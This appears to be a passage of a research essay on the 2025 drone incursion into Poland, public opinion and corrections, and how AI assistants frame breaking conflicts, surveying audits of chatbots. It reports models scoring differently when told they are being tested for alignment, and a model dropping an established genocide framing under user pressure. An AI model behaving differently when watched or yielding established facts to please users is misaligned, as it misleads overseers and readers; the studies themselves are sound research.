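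The figures for how many people saw the posts are even less informative about opinion. Res Futura put the combined reach at 118 million, about three times the population of Poland. PISM's figure for posts about the supposed Ukrainian provocation between 8 and 14 September is over 6 billion. Such totals can only count repeated or potential views, and neither measures how many people believed what they saw.

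Neither poll asked people whom they blamed. The IBRiS question, which Polskie Radio's *Poles reject 'mistake' claim on Russian drone incursion* (2025) gives in full, presupposed that the drones were Russian. The CBOS question about intent didn't name a country, so the 87% who answered "deliberate" include an unknown number who believed that Ukraine had sent the drones on purpose.

In answer to another CBOS question, 67% of respondents said the incursion was the first step in a new phase of Russian aggression against Poland, 16% called it one more incident of little significance, and 17% chose neither (Badora 2025, *Obce drony na polskim niebie*). People who believed in a Ukrainian provocation would hardly have picked the first answer. At least about two-thirds of Poles therefore probably held Russia responsible, although nobody measured the share who blamed Ukraine.

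Some people may also have hidden an unpopular view from the interviewer. Gawkowski had described doubts about intent as helping Russia, and the Council for Resilience had warned that blaming Ukraine could be a crime under Polish law if someone did it on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. These statements might have made a few people more careful on the telephone than online, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

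Journalists soon misreported the count as a poll. On 11 September, *One in three Poles blame Ukraine for the drone incursion* (Aris, 2025) attributed the finding to "a local poll", although Res Futura hadn't surveyed anyone. *Disinformation report misrepresented to claim Poles hold Kyiv responsible for drone incursion* (Jones, 2025) later reported that Res Futura's bar graph was circulating as an opinion poll in at least six languages, with millions of views. Res Futura had published the figures to warn about propaganda, but when presented as a poll they appeared to show that the propaganda had worked.

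PISM made a milder version of the same mistake. It cited the 38% as a sign of Russian disinformation's success and concluded that Polish society was vulnerable to it. The figure shows that the story about a Ukrainian provocation was common on social media, but three to six days after the incursion, large majorities gave pollsters answers that fitted the government's account.

### What hit the house at Wyryki

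An object hit the roof of a house in Wyryki-Wola, a village in eastern Poland, while the owners were home. Journalists first reported that it was a drone. Local authorities then said that it might have been debris from a drone shot down by fighter jets, while pro-Russian accounts claimed that a storm had wrecked the roof two months earlier. Prosecutors said only that they had not identified the object as a drone or part of one.

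On 16 September the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile had hit the house. In Kikot's (2025) summary of the story, a Polish F-16 had fired an AIM-120 at a drone, the missile's guidance had failed, and its safety mechanisms had stopped it from exploding. The newspaper was right that it was a missile but wrong about its type, the aircraft that fired it and whether it exploded. A year later, prosecutors established that a Dutch F-35 had fired an AIM-9X. Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) adds that the warhead's explosion caused the damage and that nobody was hurt.

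| Question | In the first days | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many drones? | 19, later 21 | More than 30, in 27 places |
| Where did they come from? | Poland: Russia. Pro-Russian accounts: Ukraine | Mobile launchers in three Russian regions and in occupied territory |
| Who gave the order? | Unknown | Prosecutors could not identify anyone and closed the case |
| Was it deliberate? | Poland: yes. NATO: undecided. Trump: perhaps a mistake | Prosecutors' finding is secret |
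| What hit the house? | A drone or debris | A missile from a Dutch F-35 |

The later findings support the Polish government's account of where the drones came from. Nearly nine in ten Poles had given a firm answer about intent within a week, when NATO had not, and prosecutors still haven't published one. Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators lean towards the view that Russia launched the drones to test Polish procedures and to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. If so, most of the public was right, but it reached that answer long before the investigation ended.

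It isn't known whether the news about the missile changed anyone's mind. Most of the CBOS interviews took place on 15 September, the day before Rzeczpospolita published its story, and the IBRiS poll was earlier still. Later surveys covered other questions. In CBOS's *Is Poland's Independence Under Threat?* (2025), 63% said Poland's independence was in danger, the highest figure since the question was first asked in 1991, but the interviews ran from 11 to 22 September, so the results mix answers from before and after the news. Polskie Radio reports an IBRiS poll of 26–27 September in which about 72% supported shooting down Russian aircraft that entered NATO airspace, but there was no earlier poll to compare it with.

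The news also gave people no strong reason to change their view of the incursion as a whole, since it changed the account of what hit the house without settling who had sent the drones. According to TWZ's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16's AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* (2025), Tusk said that Russia was to blame for the damage whatever had caused it, because it had launched the drones. The news was more likely to have reduced trust in official statements. Before it came out, 66% of people in the CBOS survey found the Polish authorities' information about the incursion credible and 27% did not. Opposition supporters were already split, 49% to 48%. Without a later survey that repeated the question, nobody can say whether trust fell.

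The first account also survived in later coverage. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) reports the prosecutors' finding that a missile destroyed the roof, but the caption under its top photograph describes the roof as destroyed by a drone. The old caption shows how an account can stay in circulation after its publisher learns it is wrong, though it isn't evidence of what the newspaper's readers believe.

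### Przewodów, where the first attribution lasted a day

An earlier Polish case was corrected much faster. On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a village near the Ukrainian border. That evening the Associated Press, citing an unnamed American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. President Zelensky also blamed Russia and called the strike an attack on collective security. Around midnight the Polish foreign ministry announced that a "Russian-made missile" had fallen on Poland.

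The ministry's phrase "Russian-made" was unusually risky. Both Russia and Ukraine used missiles of Soviet design, so the phrase did not reliably show who had fired the weapon. But a reader who had just seen the Associated Press report would very probably have taken it as confirmation that Russia had.

Within hours, President Biden said the missile's path made it unlikely that it was fired from Russia. By the middle of the next day, Polish President Andrzej Duda and NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg had both said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. The Associated Press withdrew its report. Stoltenberg added that Russia still bore ultimate responsibility because it had been attacking Ukraine, the same argument Tusk would later make about Wyryki.

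Przewodów is good evidence that officials can reverse an attribution quickly, before an alliance acts on it. Poland had been considering formally requesting consultations with its NATO allies under Article 4, but decided it did not need to. However, the speed of the official reversal does not show how quickly the public changed its mind.

The 2022 correction about the Przewodów missile was accurate, but nearly three years later it gave people a reason to doubt another attribution to Russia, for which the evidence was much stronger. According to TVP Info, Res Futura found that many of the people who blamed Ukraine for the drones in 2025 cited Przewodów. They argued that officials had blamed Russia then too, and that the missile had turned out to be Ukrainian. Pro-Russian accounts used the same argument. In 2022 it would have been safer to say at the start that nobody yet knew who had fired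 the missile, because there would have been less to correct.

### Why people go on using a corrected account

A first account tends to keep shaping people's reasoning even after it is corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. They generally remembered the correction, but many still relied on the paint and gas to explain things like why there was so much smoke. They did so less when the correction came with another cause for the fire.

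One explanation is that people build a story in which each part causes the next. A bare retraction removes the cause and leaves the rest unexplained, so people fall back on the version that made sense. The Wyryki correction supplied another cause, so in that respect it should have worked better than a statement that said only that the object was not a drone.

Other circumstances made the correction less likely to work. In a 2020 analysis of 32 studies, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections reduced the influence of misinformation but did not remove it entirely. Corrections worked less well when the original claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction was delayed. All three conditions applied at Wyryki, where the drone story had spread through established media for six days. The experiments therefore give reasons to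 expect both success and failure, and no survey measured whether the correction worked.

In *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (2005), Lewandowsky and colleagues studied the same problem using news from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The media often reported claims about the war and then retracted them. One report, that Iraqi forces had executed coalition prisoners after they surrendered, was retracted the next day. The researchers asked people in the United States, Australia and Germany about events that had happened, events that had been reported and then retracted, and events the researchers had invented. Australians and Germans gave less credence to claims they knew had been retracted, but knowing about a retraction made little difference for Americans.

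The researchers attributed the gap to suspicion. Australians and Germans were more doubtful about the official reasons for the war, and people who doubted those reasons were better at discounting retracted claims. Australia had troops in Iraq and Germany had opposed the invasion, so a government's position on the war can't explain the pattern by itself. Suspicion is a plausible explanation but not a demonstrated cause, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to be suspicious and the three countries differ in many other ways.

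If it is right, a correction will have the least effect where the public trusts the official story most, often in a country that believes it is under attack. Suspicion can also lead people to reject true claims. Some Poles who distrusted the first report about the house preferred an equally false story about a storm.

### How long a frame lasts

Findings from research on framing are less worrying. In a 2003 study, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that the way newspaper articles framed campaign finance changed people's views on it, but the effect was gone ten days later. In a 2010 study, Dennis Chong and Druckman gave people competing messages, either together or days or weeks apart. Messages received together tended to cancel out. When the messages were separated, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought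 carefully about the first message held more stable views and gave that message more weight.

Some frames fade more slowly. In a study published in 2011, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese tested people immediately after they read a news story and again after one day, one week or two weeks. The effect weakened but was still detectable after two weeks, and it was most persistent among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. They may have known enough to understand the frame but not enough to resist it.

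These findings seem to conflict with the continued influence effect, in which the first account lasts. This may be because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Framing experiments mostly measure how much weight people give to a consideration, such as free speech or public safety, and that weight can fade as other things come to mind. Experiments on corrections measure whether people still use a supposed fact to explain what happened. As the previous section described, the label "attack" can both change what readers emphasize and lead them to infer that somebody acted on purpose. The inference will probably last longer than the emphasis, although none of these experiments tested the two together.

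A frame also doesn't need to last long to matter. A government may decide how to respond within a day, so an effect that fades in ten days can last long enough to influence that decision. During a real crisis, constant repetition may also keep the effect from fading much.

### Whether opinion sets in the first hours

In *Reality Asserts Itself* (2010), the best-known argument that timing matters, the political scientists Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling argue that leaders can shape the public's view of a conflict most easily at the start. Leaders, and the president above all, know much more than anyone else about what is happening at that stage, so they can present events favourably without much risk of contradiction. This becomes harder as events accumulate and people learn more from other sources. Baum and Groeling tested their argument with news coverage of the Iraq war from 2003 to 2007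 and data from more than 200 opinion surveys.

Their argument supports the idea that framing matters more in an early period. It doesn't support limiting that period to a few hours, because the change they describe took months and years. They also don't treat opinion as fixed afterward, since they expect a long enough change in events to restore the influence of both facts and rhetoric. Their argument concerns support for a war that everybody knew was happening, and people may settle much sooner on whether a drone crossed a border by accident.

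The Polish evidence doesn't show how much sooner. The only measurement from the first day is Res Futura's count, which covers posts rather than public opinion. The earlier of the two polls began on 13 September, more than three days after the last drone crossed the border. By then most people had an answer, but they could have reached it on the morning of 10 September, after Sikorski's statement, or after hearing Trump's suggestion and the government's reply. The evidence is consistent with opinion settling within hours, but also with it taking three days.

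Many Poles may also have effectively decided before the drones arrived, because they already had a view of Russia, which had been at war with their neighbour for more than three years. As the previous section mentioned, people who are unsure who carried out a cyberattack tend to rely on their existing opinion of the suspected country. The breakdown by party in Ukrainska Pravda's *Most Poles do not believe Russian drone incursions into Polish airspace were accidental* (2025) is consistent with this. Only 4% of voters for Law and Justice, the main opposition party, thought the incursion could have been a mistake, compared with 17% of those who voted for Tusk's Civic Platform.

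Civic Platform voters were not the most certain, even though their leaders had rejected the idea of a mistake most loudly, which suggests that people did not simply follow their preferred politicians. Opposition supporters viewed Trump much more favorably than Poles overall did, but apparently didn't accept his explanation. In the CBOS survey, 47% of them thought the response of the United States and its president was sufficient, against 20% of all Poles. The party groups are small and the two surveys defined them differently, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, a suggestion from a popular foreign leader seems to have persuaded very few people who already distrusted Russia.

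An assistant's answer probably wouldn't have moved them much either. A Pole who asked on 11 September whether the drones had come by accident probably already had an opinion, and a cautious reply that intent was not yet established might have changed it very little. An assistant would have had more room to influence people on questions where they had no prior view. Presumably few had a view on what hit a particular roof in Wyryki, and the first answer they encountered was wrong.

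As with the two airliners, an answer about intent doesn't settle what to call the event. Neither Polish poll asked whether the incursion was an armed attack, a provocation or an act of war, although those are the labels most closely tied to a response. Pollsters often leave that question out. After a Russian missile fell on Polish territory on 30 July 2026, a survey reported in European Pravda's *38% of Poles dissatisfied with government response to Russian missile incident* (2026) asked people to rate the speed of the state's response, and about 38% rated it badly. An assistant could still influence which label people choose after they have made up their minds about blame. It might be able to do so for longer after an incident such as damage to an undersea cable, where people may suspect a hostile state but also know that ships drag their anchors.

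## How an assistant composes an answer about a breaking event, and where a frame enters

Suppose that an explosion wrecks a fuel depot in a port near the border with an unfriendly country, and two workers die. Three hours later, investigators have not found the cause. A minister has said that the neighbouring country had every reason to do it, and the neighbour has denied involvement. Local reporters have found that a faulty valve started a fire at the same depot in 2019. Somebody then asks an AI assistant what happened at the port. All three of these answers to the invented event would be accurate:

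| Answer | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| Two workers died in an explosion at a fuel depot near the border. A minister said the neighbouring country had every reason to do it. The neighbour denies involvement. | It was probably an attack |
| Two workers died in an explosion at a fuel depot where a faulty valve started a fire in 2019. Investigators are looking for the cause. | It was probably an accident |
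| Two workers died in an explosion at a fuel depot. Investigators don't know the cause. A minister hinted at the neighbouring country, which denies involvement. A faulty valve started a fire there in 2019. | Nobody knows yet |

If an answer said that the neighbour bombed the depot, a fact-checker could mark it wrong, because nobody has established that. The fact-checker would have to pass all three answers in the table, although omissions in the first two lead readers towards opposite conclusions. Even the third carries a frame, since it names a suspect on the word of one minister. Most audits of assistants count false statements or citations of hostile sources, so they would miss the difference between these answers.

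A frame can enter at any step as an assistant with web search composes its answer. The assistant starts with the developer's standing instructions, which users normally don't see, and the user's question. It turns the question into search terms and retrieves pages. Then it writes the reply a word or part of a word at a time, using those pages and the patterns it learned in training.

### The wording of the question

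A leading question takes an unproved claim for granted. Someone who asks "Why did the neighbour attack the port?" has already named a culprit and called the event an attack. The assistant's search is then likely to favour pages that use the word "attack". The answer may also repeat the premise, because developers train assistants to be helpful and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

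*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested how much the wording of a question matters. It was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Researchers put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, which produced 300 responses, 100 for each type of question. They then counted the responses that cited Russian state media or other sites with ties to the Russian state.

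| Type of question | Example | Responses citing such a source |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What are the main obstacles to peace? | 11% |
| Biased | Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war? | 18% |
| Malicious | A self-described journalist wants details of how Ukraine and NATO prolong the war for profit | 24% |

With 100 responses of each type, the gap between neutral and biased questions could easily be due to chance. The gap between neutral and malicious questions is less likely to be, but agreement with the user doesn't explain all of it. One neutral question asked whether anyone was committing war crimes in Ukraine, while the malicious version asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. Russian outlets publish a lot about alleged Ukrainian crimes, so a search engine that only matched the request would return more of their pages. ISD also counted citations rather than claims, and an answer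 can cite a source to dispute it.

ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok cited them about equally often for neutral, biased and malicious questions, although ISD didn't count the pro-Russian influencers whose X posts Grok quoted. Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources and sometimes declined to answer the biased and malicious questions.

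A user can also press for a different label over several turns. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested this with the 1995 killings at Srebrenica, which international courts have ruled a genocide. In one scenario, the user asked Grok 4 to remove the genocide framing from a summary's opening and present the matter as an open question among scholars. Across all the models tested, this kind of pressure was the most common trigger of failures. Models that might handle a contested question even-handedly tended to treat established facts as one side of a debate once the user asked for balance.

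In the first hours after an explosion, few facts are established, so a request for balance is often reasonable. A leading question is probably more harmful at this stage, because the assistant has little evidence to challenge its premise.

### The language of the question

People on either side of a border may ask about the same event in different languages. The earliest audits mostly measured whether the answers were equally accurate. In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity 28 questions about Russian disinformation in October 2023 and May 2024. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and the answers in Russian were the least accurate overall.

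With updates, the share of accurate English answers from Perplexity rose from 61% to 96%, but the share of accurate Russian answers from Google fell from 56% to 25% after Gemini replaced the older Bard. Some of Gemini's answers stated that a definitive response was impossible on matters the researchers considered settled. These products have changed a great deal since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

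In a study published in 2025, Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish ones. The estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people under attack, which made the same strikes sound less serious.

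Newer models still vary by language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Half of the statements expressed a pro-Russian argument and half a matching pro-Ukrainian one. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 ratings. Chupilkin then calculated a balance for each language:

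balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a negative number means that the ratings favoured Ukraine. They did so in every language, but by different amounts:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70 |
| Swedish | −54 |
| Russian | −45 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −43 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27 |

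Chupilkin matched the languages to countries and found that the ratings favoured Ukraine less where the public thought better of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and more where governments had given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies.

Some of the variation may come from poor comprehension of a language rather than bias towards Russia. If a model understands Sango poorly and rates every statement near the middle of the scale, the balance will move towards zero. That can't plausibly explain the results for Russian or Mandarin, because models have enormous amounts of training text in both languages.

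The training text is a more likely explanation for those languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a widely used training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then gave an open model extra training on such media. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, its Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

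Waight and colleagues changed the training text and observed the result, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Their experiment covered Chinese leaders and institutions, not military incidents. But a model that has learned a government's account of itself may also give more weight to its denials when that government's forces are under suspicion.

Differences between languages may be small where the press is freer. In the ISD test, 12 of 60 responses in Italian and 12 of 60 in Spanish cited Russian sources, compared with 9 of 60 each in French and German, a gap too small to show a real difference.

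### Which pages the search finds

An answer about an explosion at a port this morning depends heavily on the pages the assistant retrieves. The main danger is a data void, a question on which few reliable pages exist yet, so poor or hostile sources dominate the results. Almost every breaking event begins as a data void. The port's statement may be two lines long, while anonymous accounts have already posted a complete story that names a culprit.

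*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a case involving an invented person. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen, who did not exist. Hardly any other pages contained the name, so a search for it led mainly to the false story, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated it. If true, the claim would have meant that a Russian strike had killed a serving officer of a NATO country.

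By contrast, all the leading chatbots except DeepSeek correctly identified the Bucha massacre as a Russian atrocity, because many news organisations had covered it in many languages. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that sells AI developers data for blocking false claims. NewsGuard's tests also start from claims it knows to be false. In one test, ten chatbots repeated claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network a third of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give false answers to ordinary questions. When ISD asked questions that did not start from Pravda stories, the 300 responses contained only two links to the network.

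Retrieval can also slant answers when plenty of pages exist. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) is a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line towards America's adversaries. In late 2025, FDD researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found "state-aligned propaganda" among the sources of 57% of responses.

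That headline figure depends heavily on the definition of state-aligned. FDD applies the term to any outlet that promotes a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence, and its own regional experts classified every source. They counted Russia's TASS, China Daily, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and Qatar's Al Jazeera as state-aligned, but not the BBC, which they considered independent despite its public funding. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source, after Wikipedia and the website of the US Congress, and was cited for 52% of questions. Anyone who regards it as a serious news organisation with a government sponsor would get a lower figure. FDD also describes the propaganda as serving American adversaries, although Turkey is a NATO member.

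FDD's explanation for the pattern is convincing even if one disputes the definition. Many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI systems, while state-funded outlets publish large amounts for free. FDD cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. If the best report on the port explosion is on a site that blocks the assistant, the assistant will have to use another source.

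The wording of the question made less difference here than in ISD's test. Al Jazeera appeared in the sources for 70% of neutral questions about Gaza and for 65% of questions slanted in Israel's favour. However, every question ended with an instruction to cite sources, which ordinary users rarely add and may have made the source lists longer.

FDD found that answers were often milder than the pages they cited, so a slanted source doesn't always produce a slanted answer. In answer to one question, ChatGPT said that more than 50% of Gaza was under Israeli military control, while the headlines of two sources gave 70% and 81%. FDD treats this as a serious factual conflict, but the higher figures also covered no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, and "more than 50%" is consistent with both figures. The example still shows that counting citations is an unreliable way to measure the frame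 a reader sees.

### Summarising and choosing words

After the assistant retrieves its pages, the model selects what to mention, in what order and in which words. Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) is a small comparison of the results. On 21 July 2026, the Harvard-based project put nine questions to chatbots from five countries: Claude, France's Mistral, DeepSeek, Russia's Alice and Ukraine's Lapathoniia. One question was whether the conflict was a war or a "special military operation", the Kremlin's official term. All five chatbots, including Alice, answered that it was a war.

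That is good evidence that even a Russian product has not adopted the Kremlin's label, at least when someone asks in English. It is weaker evidence about which word the chatbots would choose unprompted, because the first question called the conflict the "Russia-Ukraine war" and the later ones called it "this war". Alice's answer to the first question described Russia as having launched a "large-scale military operation".

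All five answers used the word "war", but they disagreed about when it began and who was responsible for it continuing. Four dated it to 2022, while Lapathoniia's dated it to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Lapathoniia's answer held only Russia responsible for the war continuing, and Claude's gave Russia primary responsibility. DeepSeek's named both sides, and Mistral's blamed Russia for escalating, Ukraine for resisting and Western countries for sending aid. Readers of different answers could therefore form very different ideas about what should happen next.

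American and European chatbots tend to follow the news coverage of their own countries. In a content analysis of answers from November 2024, Roman and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude generally used the same emphasis, tone and moral judgements as most American and European news organisations. The chatbots presented Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim. The similarity was even stronger when the question identified the user as Russian or Ukrainian. If the models were simply flattering Russian users, one would expect it to be weaker for them.

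An assistant can reasonably follow the news when the news is right, as it was in saying that Russia invaded Ukraine, but doing so is risky when most newsrooms have adopted a label before anyone has confirmed it. This finding also supports the first rival hypothesis, that assistants mainly repeat labels that officials and journalists have already chosen.

Grammar can frame an event just as a label can. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) counted recurring phrases in texts that several models had written about the war. Sentences of the form "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times, and the reverse, in which Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges, 6 times. The main clause gives the news and the "despite" clause gives an obstacle, so the more common version makes Russian success sound like the natural course of events. Part of the imbalance may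 be accurate reporting, since Russian forces were advancing for much of the war. Word order can also frame a sentence about the port. "Despite denials, suspicion has fallen on the neighbour" and "Despite suspicions, the neighbour denies involvement" contain the same facts, but the first presents the suspicion as the news and the second presents the denial.

To find out whether a model treats countries differently, researchers need to keep the event the same and change only the names. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) did this with invented violations of international law. For example, in one version Russia acts against Ukraine, and in the other Ukraine does the same thing to Russia. The researchers gave 5,600 such pairs to seven models whose weights anyone can download, and asked for a legal classification, a severity rating, or the best defence of one side. A separate model, Claude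 Opus 4.5, then scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 3 on each of five measures, for a total of 0 to 15: framing, severity, depth of argument, use of legal standards and attribution of responsibility.

Because any two long answers will differ somewhat, Abboud and colleagues also tested fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Every model was less even-handed towards countries in tension or active conflict, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. On average, the framing score increased the most, followed by attribution. China and Taiwan had the highest score (5.33), followed by Russia and Ukraine (5.24), while Greece and Turkey scored 3.13.

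This audit comes closest of these to measuring classification itself. Two human annotators scored a random set of answers and largely agreed with the judging model. The average differences are modest on a 15-point scale, and the user's stated nationality had only a small net effect on which side the answers favoured. None of the seven models was a current version of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Claude. The scenarios also stated who had acted. A model's associations with the suspected country might matter more in a case like the port explosion, where nobody knows who acted, but the experiment didn't test that.

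### Developer instructions and national rules

A company can shape an answer through training examples, standing instructions, and filters that block or replace a reply. Gemini's refusals in the ISD test are a mild example. Governments can require much more. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must also pass a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion.

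*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that technical weakness was not the main cause. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove that regulation was the main cause. Most of the models date from 2023.

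Some of the Chinese models' answers were plainly false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Others left out the main point. An answer about internet censorship said only that the government manages the internet according to law. Omission would be more effective after a military incident, because a fact-checker would find little to correct. An answer might accurately report Beijing's announcement that its coast guard ships were conducting a lawful inspection, but omit that anyone disputed it.

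The difference is already visible in answers about Taiwan. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, found that three Chinese chatbots consistently described Taiwan as part of China and unification as inevitable, while ChatGPT's and Claude's answers acknowledged that Taiwan governs itself in practice. Zhang also found that the Western chatbots' answers were sometimes negative towards China. The study was small, and one researcher's judgement of tone is open to dispute, but the main contrast is too large to be explained by how the researcher classified the answers.

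*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took different positions in Chinese and English. The Chinese models did worse in English, where they refused to answer or gave official Communist Party positions. Chinese censorship can therefore also affect people who write in English.

Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, shows how a filter can work separately from the model. In *Russia's war in Ukraine*, Nilsson-Julien reports a January 2026 test by the Policy Genome project, in which researchers asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. A correct answer appeared, and then a refusal replaced it. The same test found that DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its answers to questions in Russian, or two answers out of seven.

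Western models have no equivalent state censor, but their makers' surroundings still influence them. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's region affects its choice of training data, supported languages and moderation policies, and that outsiders can't easily separate these causes. In the Poli-Bias experiment, the two Qwen models from China's Alibaba were especially uneven when a scenario involved China. In 22% of the pairs that involved tension or conflict, one of the two models rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other. After a real incident, the equivalent would be accepting an accusation against one state and dismissing the same accusation against another as implausible.

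### Different answers to the same question

Two people who ask the same assistant an identically worded question may get different labels for the event. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and most products pick one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a word has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*.

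Suppose that a model is completing the sentence "The port was the scene of an…" and has only three candidates:

| Word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| explosion | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| attack | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| accident | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Two users would see different words 54% of the time at temperature 1 and 35% of the time at 0.5. The choice of word also affects the rest of the answer, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it. A sentence about possible attackers becomes more likely after the word "attack".

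Audits have found large differences between a chatbot's answers to the same question. For *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), four people put the same 28 questions to Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat at about the same time in October 2023. The researchers graded each answer as true, partly true, false or no response. Two runs of Bing Chat received different grades on 53% of the questions, compared with 3% for two runs of Perplexity. One run of Bard rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, and another treated it as a realistic possibility. All three chatbots have changed since, but newer products still use randomness when generating answers, and a breaking event gives them less evidence to make their answers agree.

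A company's model can also behave differently in different products. FDD repeated some of its questions through the programming interfaces that software developers use, instead of the ordinary chat windows. For neutral questions about Gaza, citations of Anadolu fell from 14 to 2, and the share of questions that led to Al Jazeera fell from 70% to 45%. Researchers often use these interfaces to automate thousands of questions, so their results may not match what people see on their phones.

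A model may also respond to signs that someone is testing it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half of the trials, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence added, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell.

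The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but adding it made civilian deaths the largest influence for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, as not all of them gave more weight to civilian deaths.

Few audits are so obviously tests, and deciding whether to start a war is a different task from describing an explosion. The result is still a reason to doubt that assistants answer obviously artificial questions the same way they answer worried users. If the effect carries over to news questions, audits will tend to make assistants look more cautious than they are.

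### What pushes assistants together and what scatters them

Shared sources are probably the strongest common influence. FDD's researchers found Wikipedia among the sources for 80% of their questions, and the four Western chatbots that Roman and colleagues examined all followed the same news framing. Shared training text also makes assistants' answers more alike, which may be why GPT, Claude and Gemini together leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages. After the port explosion, a single news agency report could therefore put the word "attack" into the answers of several competing assistants within an hour. If the agency instead wrote "explosion, cause unknown", their answers would be more cautious.

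This common influence has limits. FDD reports that Claude and Gemini use different search engines, and an event covered by only a dozen web pages might look different in each. National rules create larger differences between assistants, so a Chinese and an American product may disagree most about incidents that involve their own governments.

Answers also vary at random, but this should have little effect on the public as a whole. If some users happen to get "attack" and others "accident", their errors will partly cancel out, unless the model favours one word to begin with. Leading questions and language change the answers more systematically. People who already suspect the neighbouring country are more likely to ask why it attacked, and so to receive material about an attack. People across the border ask in another language and may receive an answer closer to their own government's account.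 An assistant could therefore move the two publics further apart without changing average opinion.

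## What assistants have told people during real crises

Most conversations with assistants are private, so outsiders can't check what ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude told people on the first day of a war. Grok is the main exception, because since March 2025 users of the social network X have been able to tag it under any post and it replies publicly. Researchers therefore know far more about Grok than about its competitors, which they mostly have to study by asking the questions themselves.

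### The Israel–Iran war of June 2025

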